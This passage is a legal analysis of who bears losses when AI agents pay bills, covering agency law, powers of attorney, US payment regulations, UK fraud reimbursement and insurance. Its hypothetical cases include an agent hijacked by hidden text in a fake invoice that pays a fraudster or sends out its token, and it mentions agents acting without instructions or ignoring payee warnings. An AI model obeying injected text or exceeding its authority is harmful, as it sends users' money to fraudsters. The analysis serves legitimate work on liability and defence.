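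In their later article, Desai and Riedl argue that applying agency law directly is not the best way to understand or manage AI agents. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look to engineering for many of the solutions. For example, a payment service can refuse a transaction above a fixed limit without deciding whether the software had authority. This works well for enforcing written limits, but it doesn't settle who pays when the transaction was within the limit.

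The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* discusses who an AI agent's principal is. A trainer, a host, a developer and a user may all shape what the agent does. The user's role varies. If an airline's AI agent books a ticket for a customer, the customer is the third party, even though the agent is serving the customer. If a literary agency uses AI agents to pitch an author's book, the author's legal agent is the agency, not the software.

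That arrangement gives the user someone who can owe duties and pay damages. But *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that companies can use their terms of service to narrow those duties. Some professions have duties that a contract cannot remove. California, for instance, licenses talent agents and forbids them to split fees with employers. Most of the work AI agents do has no comparable rules.

### Cases B, C and D under both views

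Under the "instrument" view, what the bill-paying agent does is the user's own act. Under the "legal agent" view, a court treats the agent as it would a human bookkeeper with the same instructions. The table covers disputes between the user and the person who received the money. A dispute with the bank would follow payment law, which largely displaces these rules.

| Case | AI agent as instrument | AI agent as legal agent |
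|---|---|---|
| B: payment to the fraudster | User can reclaim the money because of the fraud | Same result, since the fraudster cannot rely on apparent authority |
| B, changed: hijacked agent orders goods from an honest shop | User probably pays | User pays if the shop's reasonable belief is traceable to the user's conduct |
| C: $1,800 paid on a $180 water bill | Utility must refund or credit the extra $1,620 | Same result |
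| D: genuine bill paid from savings | Biller keeps the payment | Same result |

The views agree on the original three cases because, in each, either the recipient committed fraud or the case can be decided on other grounds. The water utility was owed only $180, regardless of who made the mistake. But the biller in case D was owed the full amount and had no reason to care which account the money came from.

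The result in case B changes if the shop is honest. Under the instrument view, the order is the user's act, so the user needs a defence, such as a mistake that the shop should have noticed. Under the legal agent view, the shop has to connect its belief that the agent had authority to something the user did, such as paying for the agent's earlier orders. *CSX* suggests that the shop's claim would be weak if it had only an email from the user's address.

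The Davos sponsorship raises this issue. Yao argues that a general request to arrange meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment, which is a good argument against actual authority. The organisers could answer that the agreement was the user's own act, made through his software, or that he had made the agent look authorised. American instrument rules would favour them on the first point, while the second would depend on what he did to create that impression. However, Swiss law might govern the contract. The user later made a much smaller payment to attend, but this looks more like a new bargain than ratification of the sponsorship.

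Case D also shows a limit of actual authority. If the user told a human bookkeeper to pay from checking, the bookkeeper had no authority to use savings and could owe the user any lost interest. If the user only said "pay the bills" and gave access to both accounts, the bookkeeper might reasonably have thought either would do. The payment would then be authorised, whatever the user had privately intended. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that repeatedly allowing an AI agent to perform a kind of task may create implied authority. A user who saw several payments from savings and said nothing would therefore have a weaker complaint about the next one.

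An AI agent has no money and no legal duties, so it cannot compensate the user even where a human bookkeeper would have to. The user would need a claim against the provider, and that claim could depend on treating the provider as the legal agent.

The two views differ again when an AI agent harms an outsider. Suppose the hijacked agent forwards the fraudulent invoice to the user's contacts, and one of them pays it. Under the instrument view, the contact would normally have to show that the user was careless to hold the user liable. If a court treated the agent as an employee, the user could be liable for the agent's careless act without being personally at fault. The frolic rule would not help the user much, since an employee deceived by a fraudster still means to serve the employer. *Agents Aren't Agents* similarly treats an AI agent's deviations as within the scope of its work, but would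 hold the provider responsible.

A court could instead compare the agent to an independent contractor, whose methods the user does not control, in which case the user would usually not be liable. Kolt quotes Oliver's warning that such a rule would reward people for failing to control their AI programs. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, California has since January 2026 barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not specify how to divide responsibility between the user and the provider.

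## Powers of attorney: misuse of a valid authority

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another to act for them, for example by paying bills, selling a house or closing a bank account. Many people sign one in case dementia or illness later leaves them unable to manage their own money. The person authorised is a legal agent, so the general rules of agency apply. Legislators have added further rules because a bank can check that the document is genuine and what it allows, but not whether the principal wants a particular withdrawal. The same problem arises with AI agents.

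### The Uniform Power of Attorney Act

The main American model is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2006), which has force only in states that enact it. Its drafters describe an exchange in which banks and other businesses must normally accept a power of attorney but need not investigate the legal agent. Protection against abuse comes mainly from the legal agent's duties, limits on what a general grant covers, and court review.

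Section 114 requires a legal agent to do what the principal would reasonably expect, as far as the legal agent actually knows it, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. The legal agent must also act in good faith and stay within the document's scope. The principal cannot waive any of these duties. Other duties, such as loyalty, ordinary care, and keeping a record of every receipt and payment, apply unless the document changes them. The legal agent does not have to report regularly but must normally produce accounts within 30 days if the principal, a guardian or a protective agency asks. Relatives and caregivers cannot demand accounts, but they can ask a court to review the legal agent's conduct. A legal agent who breaks the rules must compensate for the resulting loss.

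Some acts need express permission, even if the document otherwise lets the legal agent do everything the principal could do. Section 201 lists these acts, which include making gifts, changing a trust, changing who receives an account when the principal dies, and passing the authority on to someone else. The Act's standard form puts these powers under a separate warning, and the principal has to initial each one to grant it.

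Section 119 protects a relying party, which is a bank or other business that accepts the legal agent's act as the principal's. If a notary appears to have verified the signature, a bank that honestly accepts the document may treat both the document and the legal agent's use of it as proper. It loses this protection only if it actually knows of a problem. A company counts as knowing only if the employee who handles the transaction knows.

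The drafters were responding to frequent refusals to accept powers of attorney. In a national survey, mostly of lawyers, 63% reported occasional difficulty getting them accepted and 17% reported frequent difficulty. Whitton (2007), who led the drafting, warned that a power of attorney is of little use if banks and others will not honour it. Section 120 therefore gives a bank seven business days to accept the document or ask for supporting papers. A bank that refuses without a good reason faces a court order and the other side's legal costs. A bank may refuse if it honestly believes that the legal agent lacks authority, or if it reports suspected abuse. In one Florida case described by JD Supra, a man won $64,000 from Bank of America after it rejected his authority over his father's account.

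Under Section 110, a power of attorney ends when the principal dies or revokes it. But if a bank accepts it in good faith without knowing it has ended, the transaction still binds the principal or the heirs. A power of attorney does not expire with age, so one signed twenty years ago can still be valid.

### How often people abuse powers of attorney

The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives official figures for England and Wales, where the office registers powers of attorney and investigates complaints about their use.

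| Year to 31 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Powers of attorney on the register | 10,620,245 |
| Concerns raised with the office | 13,183 |
| Concerns accepted for investigation | 3,645 |
| Investigations closed | 2,982 |
| Closed investigations that led to court action | About 390 (13%) |

That is about 12 concerns for every 10,000 registered powers, and about 4 court actions for every 100,000. Neither figure measures the rate of abuse. The concerns include complaints about deputies, whom a court appoints and who are not on this register. The register also includes powers that nobody has used yet, so the rate among those in active use is probably higher. Abuse can also go unreported, because a principal with dementia may never notice that money is missing.

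*Investigations at OPG* (2026) explains that only about a third of the previous year's concerns fell within the office's legal powers, so the office was not judging the other concerns false when it rejected them. Of the investigations it closed, 82% ended in "no further action", which covers both unsupported complaints and problems that the investigation resolved. In one such case, a care home had threatened to evict a resident over unpaid fees. The investigators found that relatives had struggled to decide whether to sell the resident's house, and they found no abuse.

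Trends are even harder to measure. The number of concerns rose by 17% in a year while the number accepted for investigation fell slightly, which the office attributes partly to stricter screening. The office also revised its count of investigations closed in the previous year down from 3,465 to 2,959 after cleaning its data.

### Tillie Flinn's certificates of deposit

In June 1987, Tillie Flinn signed a form cut from a magazine that gave her nephew James Flanders and his wife Martha power of attorney. On the morning of 13 January 1988, Martha Flanders took the form to Capitol Federal, a savings institution in Kansas, with five of Flinn's certificates of deposit and a letter asking to cash them. About half an hour later, Capitol Federal gave her cheques for $135,791.34, some payable to her and some to the couple. Flinn died that day. The couple spent the money on themselves.

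Flinn's estate sued Capitol Federal and lost. In *Bank IV Olathe v. Capitol Fed'l Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1992), the Supreme Court of Kansas held that Capitol Federal had to make three checks:

1. Compare the signature on the power of attorney with the one on file.
2. Identify the person asking for the money as the legal agent named in the document.
3. Determine whether the transaction was within the document's scope.

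It had made them all, and it did not have to find out whether Flinn had been competent when she signed, whether she was still alive, or whether she wanted the withdrawal. The court reasoned that a telephone call could not have settled the last point, because the employee would not have known who was answering. Insisting on a meeting with the principal would have made powers of attorney useless for people who are ill or away. The estate bore the loss. It had a separate suit against the couple but could not trace the money.

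Two judges would have sent the case to trial. In their view, a bank officer who handles an unusual transaction and has reason to suspect theft should either ask questions or pay in a way that protects the customer. The officer had never met Flinn or the Flanderses, the signature was shaky, and cashing the certificates early cost Flinn $4,757.70 in interest. The majority answered that even if the cheques had been payable to Flinn, the couple could have deposited them and then paid themselves. That is true, but the extra step would have given another bank a chance to notice a problem, at almost no cost to Capitol Federal.

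The case arose under an older uniform law, but the 2006 Act would probably lead to the same result. The couple would have needed express permission to give themselves Flinn's money. However, a cheque in a legal agent's own name is not necessarily a gift, and Section 119 would protect a bank that did not actually know the cheque was a gift.

Banks sometimes lose these cases. The Kansas court distinguished a Georgia case in which a bank had accepted a father's certificate of deposit as security for his son's personal loan. That bank lost because it knew the son was using the power for himself. The Mississippi Secretary of State cites an Oregon decision that a legal agent's self-dealing should have prompted the bank to inquire.

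The result can also change when the document is forged. The law firm Woods Rogers' *When Good Faith Is Not Enough* describes *Harwood v. Chinchilla* (2025), in which a property manager attached the notarised signature page of a genuine power of attorney to a fake one and borrowed $750,000 against the owners' land. A Virginia appeals court voided the loan, so the lender could not collect from the owners. The uniform Act protects people who rely on a document that a notary has "purportedly" verified, but Virginia had deleted that word and added an exception for forged signatures. Under the original wording, the owners would probably have borne the loss. The lender has appealed.

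### Where the comparison with AI agents holds

In both the Flinn case and the bill-paying example, a genuine authority concealed a wrongful act. The three Kansas checks have close equivalents for tokens. A bank's server checks that a token is valid, much as the clerk compared signatures, and that the request is within the token's scopes. The check of Martha Flanders's identity has an equivalent only for tokens tied to a secret, and that equivalent could catch the thief in case A. In cases B, C and D, the right agent presents a valid token for a permitted payment, so all three checks succeed, but the loss still occurs.

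The Act holds the bank and the legal agent to different standards when a permitted transaction goes against the principal's purpose. The bank may rely on what the document allows, while the legal agent must also respect what they know the principal expects. In case D, a human legal agent who knew that the savings account was off limits would have breached this duty, but the bank would still be protected.

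A New Zealand complaint is even closer to the case of an AI agent that uses its owner's login. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank acted appropriately in power of attorney dispute* (2021), Brendan held a power of attorney for Maren, but her bank refused to give him internet access to her account. Maren gave him her own login, and he set up term deposits and messaged the bank in her name. Eight years later, she discovered that he had been putting his own money in her account to reduce his tax. The Scheme found that the bank had missed no warning signs and that it was not the bank's job to judge whether he was acting in her interest. The bank had telephoned Maren several times, and she had confirmed that she was happy for Brendan to act for her. The bank could not learn from this general consent what he was using the account for, and a user's general consent to an AI agent would be no more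 informative.

### The nephew who pays a fake invoice

The comparison is weaker on blame. Martha Flanders took the money for herself, and the estate could sue her. A dishonest legal agent can also go to prison. In *Epstein v. Bochko* (2017), an Illinois court considered two caregivers who had obtained a power of attorney from a 95-year-old woman and moved more than $250,000 of her savings to Ukraine. One went to prison and the other fled the country. The credit union was not liable, although it had dealt with the woman in person and had never seen the power of attorney. The court held that the loss should fall on those who had defrauded her. A victim may recover little if the wrongdoers have spent the money or disappeared, but they still owe it.

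A hijacked AI agent is more like an honest nephew who receives a convincing fake invoice and pays it with his aunt's money. Under Section 114, his liability depends on whether he used the care that legal agents ordinarily use in similar circumstances. If he did, he owes her nothing and she can recover only from the fraudster, but if he paid an obviously false bill without looking at it, he has to repay her.

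That standard is difficult to apply to an AI agent. A person reading the invoice in case B would not see the hidden text, so the software would almost always compare badly with a careful human bookkeeper. Comparing it with other AI agents could excuse it, because they are all vulnerable to prompt injection. A fairer standard would be based on the precautions the provider could reasonably have taken, such as requiring confirmation before the agent pays someone new.

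The provider is also the only party on the AI agent's side that could owe these duties. The Act defines an agent as a "person", which includes companies but not software. A provider that accepted written authority to manage a user's money might fit the definition, but it could argue that it supplies a tool and does not act for the user.

### Which rules could apply to AI agents

The rule on express grants is the best candidate for copying. A general permission to "manage my accounts" could exclude paying new recipients, changing passwords or recovery addresses, deleting data, and giving another program access. Section 201 already has a counterpart to the last exclusion. The "Allow All" grant in the Vercel incident would then have allowed less than its name suggests. The rule could work better for software than for people, because a server can refuse the act automatically, while a bank clerk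 has to interpret a document. However, it would stop the payment in case B only if the user had not allowed payments to new recipients, and a person connecting an app in a few seconds may tick every box.

The duty to provide accounts on demand would also transfer well to AI agents, as long as it fell on the provider. The provider should not need 30 days to produce records that a computer already holds. A useful account would include what the agent read, whose instruction it followed and what it paid. The agent's own explanation would be weak evidence, as the PocketOS "confession" was. A guardian or protective agency should also be able to request the records, since some users will lose the ability to check for themselves.

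The rule on revocation offers a clear way to divide losses. The user bears them until the bank learns that the agent's authority has ended, and the bank bears them afterwards. A bank that issues its own tokens can record a cancellation at once. Partial cancellation is harder. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank communication over power of attorney request inadequate* (2025), a customer revoked the authority over his accounts, but the following month one of the people who had held it arranged a $20,000 transfer from an account the customer shared. A user who disconnects an AI agent could leave a shared account open in the same way. The rule that authority never expires with age should not be copied. It helps people planning for dementia, but it would keep a forgotten agent connected for years.

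The duty to accept an authority has less justification for AI agents. It exists because some principals cannot act for themselves and would otherwise need a guardian or conservator. In the Flinn litigation, the trial court put the cost of setting up a conservatorship at about $10,000. Most users of a bill-paying agent can pay the bill themselves. A narrower duty might still make sense for people who depend on such software because of a disability.

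The rule on good-faith reliance would be the most dangerous one to apply unchanged to AI agents. Section 119 places the loss on the principal, who then has a claim against a dishonest or careless legal agent. A user whose AI agent is hijacked may have no such claim. A test of actual knowledge would also protect an automated bank almost completely, because no employee handles the payment. The Kansas dissenters' test would suit automated payments better, since a bank's computers can compare each payment with earlier ones and pause those that look wrong. Under Section 122, laws on financial institutions prevail over the Act where they conflict, so the Act would not override the separate rules on electronic payments.

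## Bank transfers made by a hijacked agent

For payments from a personal account in the United States, those separate rules come mainly from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. They determine when a bank must refund a disputed transfer. Their usual examples are lost cards and stolen PINs, so applying them to an AI agent that follows a fraudster's instructions takes some work.

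### What counts as an unauthorised transfer

The definition is in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation. A transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

1. A person other than the consumer initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to initiate it.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

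A "person" is a human being or an organisation, such as a company or a trust, but not software. When an AI agent sends a transfer, a court therefore has to decide whether the customer, the company that provides the agent or, after a hijack, the fraudster initiated it.

The second condition refers only to actual authority, so a bank cannot defeat a claim just by showing that the request looked genuine. A shop might be able to do so by relying on apparent authority. The third condition excludes transfers that helped the customer, for example by paying a debt the customer owed.

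Some transfers are excluded even if they meet all three conditions. One exclusion covers customers who act with fraudulent intent, alone or with an accomplice. Another covers transfers that the bank or its staff initiate, although under the official comments a customer is not liable for a bank employee's errors or fraud.

The exclusion that matters most for AI agents covers transfers by a person to whom the customer "furnished" an access device. An access device is a card, code or other means the customer may use to make transfers, so it includes a password. That person's transfers are not unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

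The official comments apply this rule strictly. A customer who gives a relative or co-worker a card and permission to use it is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission. For example, if a customer lends a debit card to a brother so that he can withdraw $100, and he withdraws $600, the customer bears the whole $600.

The comments, however, treat a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a customer who gives a password to a caller posing as the bank has not "furnished" it. The FAQs show how the agency reads the regulation but carry less weight than the regulation itself.

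### How much the customer can lose

A customer's share of the loss from an unauthorised transfer depends on how quickly they report it. The limits are in *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The examples below assume that a thief has stolen an access device.

| What the thief takes | When the customer reports it | Most the customer can lose |
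|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| $1,800 in those two days, then $300 | After the second theft | $350 |
| $1,800 in those two days, then another $1,800 | After the second theft | $500 |
| $1,800 more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an earlier theft | After the later theft | $1,800, plus up to $500 for earlier thefts |

In the last three rows, the bank must also show that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers. A customer's carelessness does not raise the limits. For example, someone who writes a PIN on a debit card keeps the same protection, according to the CFPB.

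These limits do not apply when the customer furnished the access device to the person who made the transfer. A customer whose agent was hijacked could therefore lose either $50 or the full $1,800, depending on how a court reads the definition.

### Cases A to D under Regulation E

| Case | Another person initiated it | No actual authority | No benefit | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stolen token | Yes, the thief | Yes | Yes | Bank refunds all but $50 or less, if the customer reports promptly |
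| B: fraudulent invoice | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Uncertain |
| C: misread water bill | Only if the provider did | Disputed | No | Customer recovers $1,620 from the utility |
| D: payment from savings | Only if the provider did | Depends on what the user said | No | No refund |

Case A is the easiest. The CFPB gives an almost identical example of an unauthorised transfer, in which a customer shares account details with a company and a fraudster gets them by hacking into the company's computers. The customer furnished access to the company but not to the fraudster.

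In case D, the payment settled a genuine bill, so the customer benefited. The customer in case C also benefited, because the utility must credit or refund the overpayment. The customer could still report an "incorrect" transfer, which Regulation E treats as a separate kind of error. But the bank sent the amount the agent requested, so the complaint would probably fail.

In case B, the bank can argue that the customer bears the loss no matter who initiated the transfer. If the agent is only a tool, the customer initiated the payment through it, just as a customer who sets up a monthly transfer is responsible for each payment. If the provider initiated it, the provider counts as a person because it is a company, but the customer furnished it with access and must bear the loss when it exceeds its authority. The fraudster only sent an email and never held the token or contacted the bank. Regulation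 E does not normally protect a customer who personally makes a payment after reading a fraudulent email.

The customer's best answer is that the fraudster initiated the transfer. He chose the payee and the amount, he had no authority, and the customer never gave him access to the account. On this argument, it helps the customer that software is not a person, because the exclusion for furnished access applies only to a person who was given that access.

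One of the CFPB's examples supports the customer. A fraudster hacks into someone's phone and uses its mobile wallet to make a transfer. The agency treats the transfer as unauthorised, even though the phone sent the request using access that its owner set up. In case B, the fraudster controls the agent with hidden text instead of malicious code.

The comparison to a hacked phone is good but incomplete, because the phone carries out whatever the hacker enters, whereas the agent's job was to decide which invoices to pay. If hidden text in the invoice dictated the payment, the case is close to the hacked phone. If the invoice had no hidden text and simply demanded money for work nobody had done, the case would look more like an ordinary scam that deceived software instead of a person.

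The type of credential also matters. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that under Regulation E, sharing a password shifts liability to the customer. That is right for a customer who types a bank password into an agent, because the customer has plainly furnished an access device. But a bank issues a token directly to the agent's provider, and the customer never holds it. The customer could argue that the token is not something "the consumer" may use to make transfers, so no access device was furnished. The bank would reply that the customer approved the connection and uses the token through the agent.

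The bank would therefore probably win if the agent used a shared password, but either side could win if it used a token. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect AI agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. EFTA would give the customer one advantage in court by making the bank prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. The bank's records look the same for a hijack as for a theft, so they would be weak evidence of authorisation.

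If the bank won case B, the customer's loss would, oddly, depend on who made the transfer. If the hidden text led the agent to make the $1,800 payment, the customer would lose all of it. If the same text led the agent to email its token to the fraudster, who then made the transfer himself, the transfer would probably be unauthorised, and a customer who reported it promptly would lose at most $50.

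Whichever reading is right, the bank must investigate a complaint promptly and review the relevant information in its own records. The CFPB once found that an institution broke this rule by automatically rejecting complaints from customers who had dealt with the same merchant before. A bank that rejected every complaint involving an AI agent would risk the same finding.

The customer may also have rights against the agent's provider under Regulation E. The regulation can cover a bill payment company that does not hold the customer's account, if the company issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A provider that sold a bill-paying agent with its own login might meet that test and have to investigate errors as a bank does. The maker of a general-purpose agent would argue that it supplies software and never agreed to provide transfers.

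### New bank terms in late 2026

Large American banks first tried to keep agents out. On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that Morgan Stanley had started blocking outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Beliūnas dates the first blocks to about a week earlier.

Unnamed sources told Mills that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions in an account. Some banks had also traced agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. That statement is consistent with the other reports, since most of them concern agents that customers had given access.

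Most banks offer or plan to offer read-only access, which lets an agent view accounts but not move money. This would prevent the loss in all four cases, but the agent could no longer pay bills.

Several banks changed their contracts in November. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi now treats an outside agent's actions as those of the customer who gave it access, and holds the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent. PNC and Citizens also hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) notes that the banks are tightening these terms while building their own AI assistants.

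Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. Its notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says the bank "may" treat requests sent through an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. The bank also reserves the right to block particular tools.

The agreement is stricter than the notice. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new Section 15, under which an agent's requests are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Under that section, the bank does not commit to checking the requests, even when someone has manipulated what the agent reads, such as through prompt injection. This describes case B almost exactly. The definition of an AI agent also includes software that takes no autonomous action, so it might cover an ordinary bookkeeping script.

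The bank already had a similar rule for people. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May lets a customer appoint a delegate to use an account. The customer authorises all of the delegate's actions, "including those you did not want or intend", and must supervise the delegate. Section 15 extends much the same approach to software. However, the bank offers customers tools to limit what some human delegates can do, and these limits don't apply to an agent that has been given the customer's password.

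Faisal reports that customers must also revoke an agent's access themselves, keep evidence of this and produce it if the bank asks. The customer remains responsible for what the agent does until the bank receives notice, so a user who only deletes the agent's app or disconnects the bank in the provider's settings could still be liable for a later payment.

### How far a contract can override the statute

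EFTA prohibits any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under the Act. According to the CFPB, a contract written to restrict those rights is itself a violation. Regulation E lets a contract lower the customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer but not raise it.

The effect of the new terms therefore depends on how the statute treats the transfer. If a customer gave a password to someone who then exceeded their authority, the law already makes the customer liable, and the contract changes little. If a thief stole the agent's token, as in case A, the contract cannot take away the customer's right to a refund, so Citi's reported rule on hacked agents is doubtful.

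Case B is harder because Wells Fargo could present Section 15 as proof of authority rather than a waiver. The customer agreed in advance that the agent's requests would count as the customer's own, and the CFPB accepts that a customer can give a third party actual authority. But Section 15 only "deems" the requests to be the customer's, and a customer who told an agent to pay real bills did not actually authorise it to pay a fraudster. If the contract treats that payment as authorised and the customer loses a refund as a result, it works as a waiver.

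Both Wells Fargo texts make an exception where the law requires one. The May agreement holds customers responsible for their delegates "unless prohibited by applicable law", and Faisal finds a similar exception in the new section. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing customers as fully liable for their agents' incorrect transfers. Michelle's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) is closer to the law in saying that they "could be" responsible. But the exception helps only customers who know about it, and someone who has read that using an agent is "AT YOUR OWN RISK" may never ask for a refund.

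Keeping a record of revoking an agent's access is sensible, but a bank that refused a refund only because the customer had no record would be shifting a burden of proof that EFTA places on the bank. Under Regulation E, customers are expected to notify the bank, so revoking access only with the agent's provider may not be enough. But customers can report a lost or stolen access device by telephone, and that notice counts once they have taken reasonable steps to give it, whether or not the right employee receives it. A court would probably treat notice that an agent's authority has ended the same way.

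PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that regulators had begun to examine whether lenders were treating people unfairly when assigning liability for AI agents.

### Credit cards under Regulation Z

If the bill-paying agent used a credit card instead of a bank account, Regulation Z would apply. It limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, even if the cardholder reports it late. However, it defines unauthorised use more narrowly, as use by someone with no actual, implied or apparent authority, so a card issuer has more ways to argue that an agent was authorised.

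The official comments on Regulation Z contain the same rule about a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, but their rule on fraud is broader. It covers a person who obtained the card through fraud "or otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, while the comments on Regulation E mention only a person who obtained the access device. In case B, the fraudster never had the customer's credentials, so a cardholder could win the dispute under the broader wording.

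A cardholder may not need to win that argument, because Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that were not delivered as agreed. An invoice for plumbing work that never happened fits this rule regardless of who authorised the payment. The cardholder normally has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to dispute it in writing. They can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, whereas a customer whose money has already left a checking account has to recover it.

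The same rule does not help if a hijacked agent orders real goods from an honest shop and has them sent to the fraudster. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so whether the agent had authority matters again.

### Business transfers under UCC Article 4A

Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Faisal notes that under Wells Fargo's agreement, the consumer liability limits "do not apply to business accounts". For a business, the main rules on electronic transfers are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that every state has adopted.

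Suppose a small company's AI agent pays $18,000 to a fraudster after reading a doctored invoice. Under Section 4A-202, the company bears the loss if it authorised the payment order or if agency law makes the order binding on it. Even if neither is true, the company normally bears the loss if:

- it had agreed with the bank on a security procedure, such as a password and a code
- the procedure was a commercially reasonable way of preventing unauthorised orders
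- the bank followed the procedure, acted in good faith and obeyed any written limits the company had set.

The agent logs in with the company's own credentials, so the payment passes the security procedure. Section 4A-203 lets the company shift the loss to the bank, but only if it can prove that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who had gained access to its payment systems or obtained security information from a source it controlled. Whether the company was at fault does not matter. In a hijack, the fraudster acts through the company's payment system, so this defence would probably fail.

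The company has a better chance in case A. If an intruder took the token from the provider's servers, the company could argue that it did not control the source of the leak. The bank would answer that the company chose the provider and entrusted it with payments. But the test under section 4A-203 is who caused the order, and a thief who attacks the provider is not someone the company entrusted.

Courts look closely at the protections the bank offered. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used a company's login to order payments of about $589,000. A federal appeals court held the bank's security procedure commercially unreasonable, partly because the bank's software had flagged the payments as risky and the bank did not act. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a title company lost $440,000 after declining a system that required two employees to approve each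 payment. The bank won because it had offered that protection. A company that lets one AI agent hold both employees' logins would remove the protection as completely as if it had declined it.

Written limits on what the bank may pay may be a company's best defence. If the bank has agreed to pay only listed suppliers and then accepts an order for someone else, it cannot rely on the security procedure to make the company bear the loss. Article 4A also restricts how far a contract can change these rules, so a clause like Section 15 could not simply make every agent's order binding, although the statutory rules already favour the bank in most hijacks.

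### Deceived payers in the United Kingdom

British law gives more protection to victims of "authorised push payment" fraud, in which someone tricks a customer into making a bank transfer. Since October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator's rules have required banks to reimburse these victims. The rules cover consumers, very small businesses and small charities, and apply to Faster Payments, the system that carries most online transfers within the country.

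The sending bank reimburses the customer up to £85,000 and recovers half of what it pays from the receiving bank. The sending bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability made them less able to protect themselves.

These rules would help an ordinary customer who reads a fake invoice and pays it. For the rules to apply, a fraudster must "manipulate, deceive or persuade" a consumer into paying the wrong recipient or paying for a purpose the consumer did not intend. In case B, the money went to the wrong recipient, but the fraudster deceived the agent, and the customer may not have known the payment was being made.

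The customer could instead claim that the payment was unauthorised. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment. In most cases where the customer was neither fraudulent nor grossly negligent, it can deduct no more than £35. The bank would answer that the customer had consented by giving the agent standing permission to pay bills.

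A bank could contest both claims by arguing that the customer consented through the agent but that nobody deceived the customer. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because if the agent's decision to pay counts as the customer's consent, deceiving the agent into that decision should count as deceiving the customer. The purpose of the reimbursement rules supports this reading, since the fraudster takes the same money with the same false invoice whether it deceives the customer or the agent. But the rules were written with a human payer in mind, and a court or the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with banks, might read "consumer" literally.

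The exception for gross negligence could become important if banks start to warn customers against AI agents. Most British banks check whether a payee's name matches the account number before sending a new payment. If an agent ignored a mismatch, the bank might blame the customer for letting software handle the warning. That alone should not count as gross negligence, which means much more than ordinary carelessness. But a customer who had already seen the agent ignore such warnings would have a weaker claim. Cases C and D involve no fraudster, so the reimbursement rules would not cover them.

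## Insurance policies that pay for unauthorised access

A company that cannot get its money back from the bank may turn to its insurer. An insurance policy applies only if a specified event, called the trigger, has occurred. After a loss through an AI agent, a company would probably look at its cyber, crime and professional liability policies, whose triggers mostly involve an intruder, a fraudster or a client who sues.

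### What triggers each policy

A cyber policy pays mainly for the costs that follow an attack on computers, such as restoring data and notifying the people affected. For example, the Professional Liability Fund offers a *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement* with its 2026 excess cover for Oregon law firms. It pays to recover data after a "Security Breach", meaning "a failure of computer security to prevent" certain events. These include unauthorised access or use, which covers both use by an unauthorised person and use of a computer "in an unauthorized manner".

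The PLF wording covers lost money only in a separate section on electronic crime. Crime policies, which insure against theft and fraud, also cover lost money. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit’s Fraudulent Payments Coverage Ruling Has Implications for Cyber Insurance Purchasers* (2022) notes that the first two covers below are common in both kinds of policy:

- Computer fraud: the loss results directly from "the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer" of money or property. Several insurers use these words.
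- Funds transfer fraud: someone else sends the bank an instruction in the company's name. PLF's version requires that this happen "without the Covered Party's knowledge or consent".
- Social engineering: a fraudster tricks the company into sending the money itself. PLF's version requires a false statement that the company "relied upon in good faith".

Insurers commonly cap social engineering cover at a sublimit well below the policy's main limit. Suppose a company has $1 million of crime cover with a $100,000 sublimit for social engineering, and an employee sends $200,000 to a fraudster. The company recovers at most half of its loss if the claim is classed as social engineering, but could recover all of it, less the deductible, if the claim is classed as computer fraud. Social engineering cover can also come with strict conditions. For example, PLF does not pay if the company acted on an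 instruction without first checking it through a different channel from the one it arrived by.

Professional liability insurance pays when a client claims compensation for a mistake in the insured company's work, which policies often call an "act, error or omission". A bookkeeping firm might use it if its AI agent sent a client's money to a fraudster. It would not cover a company that lost only its own money, because no client would have a claim.

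### Authorised users and authorised payments

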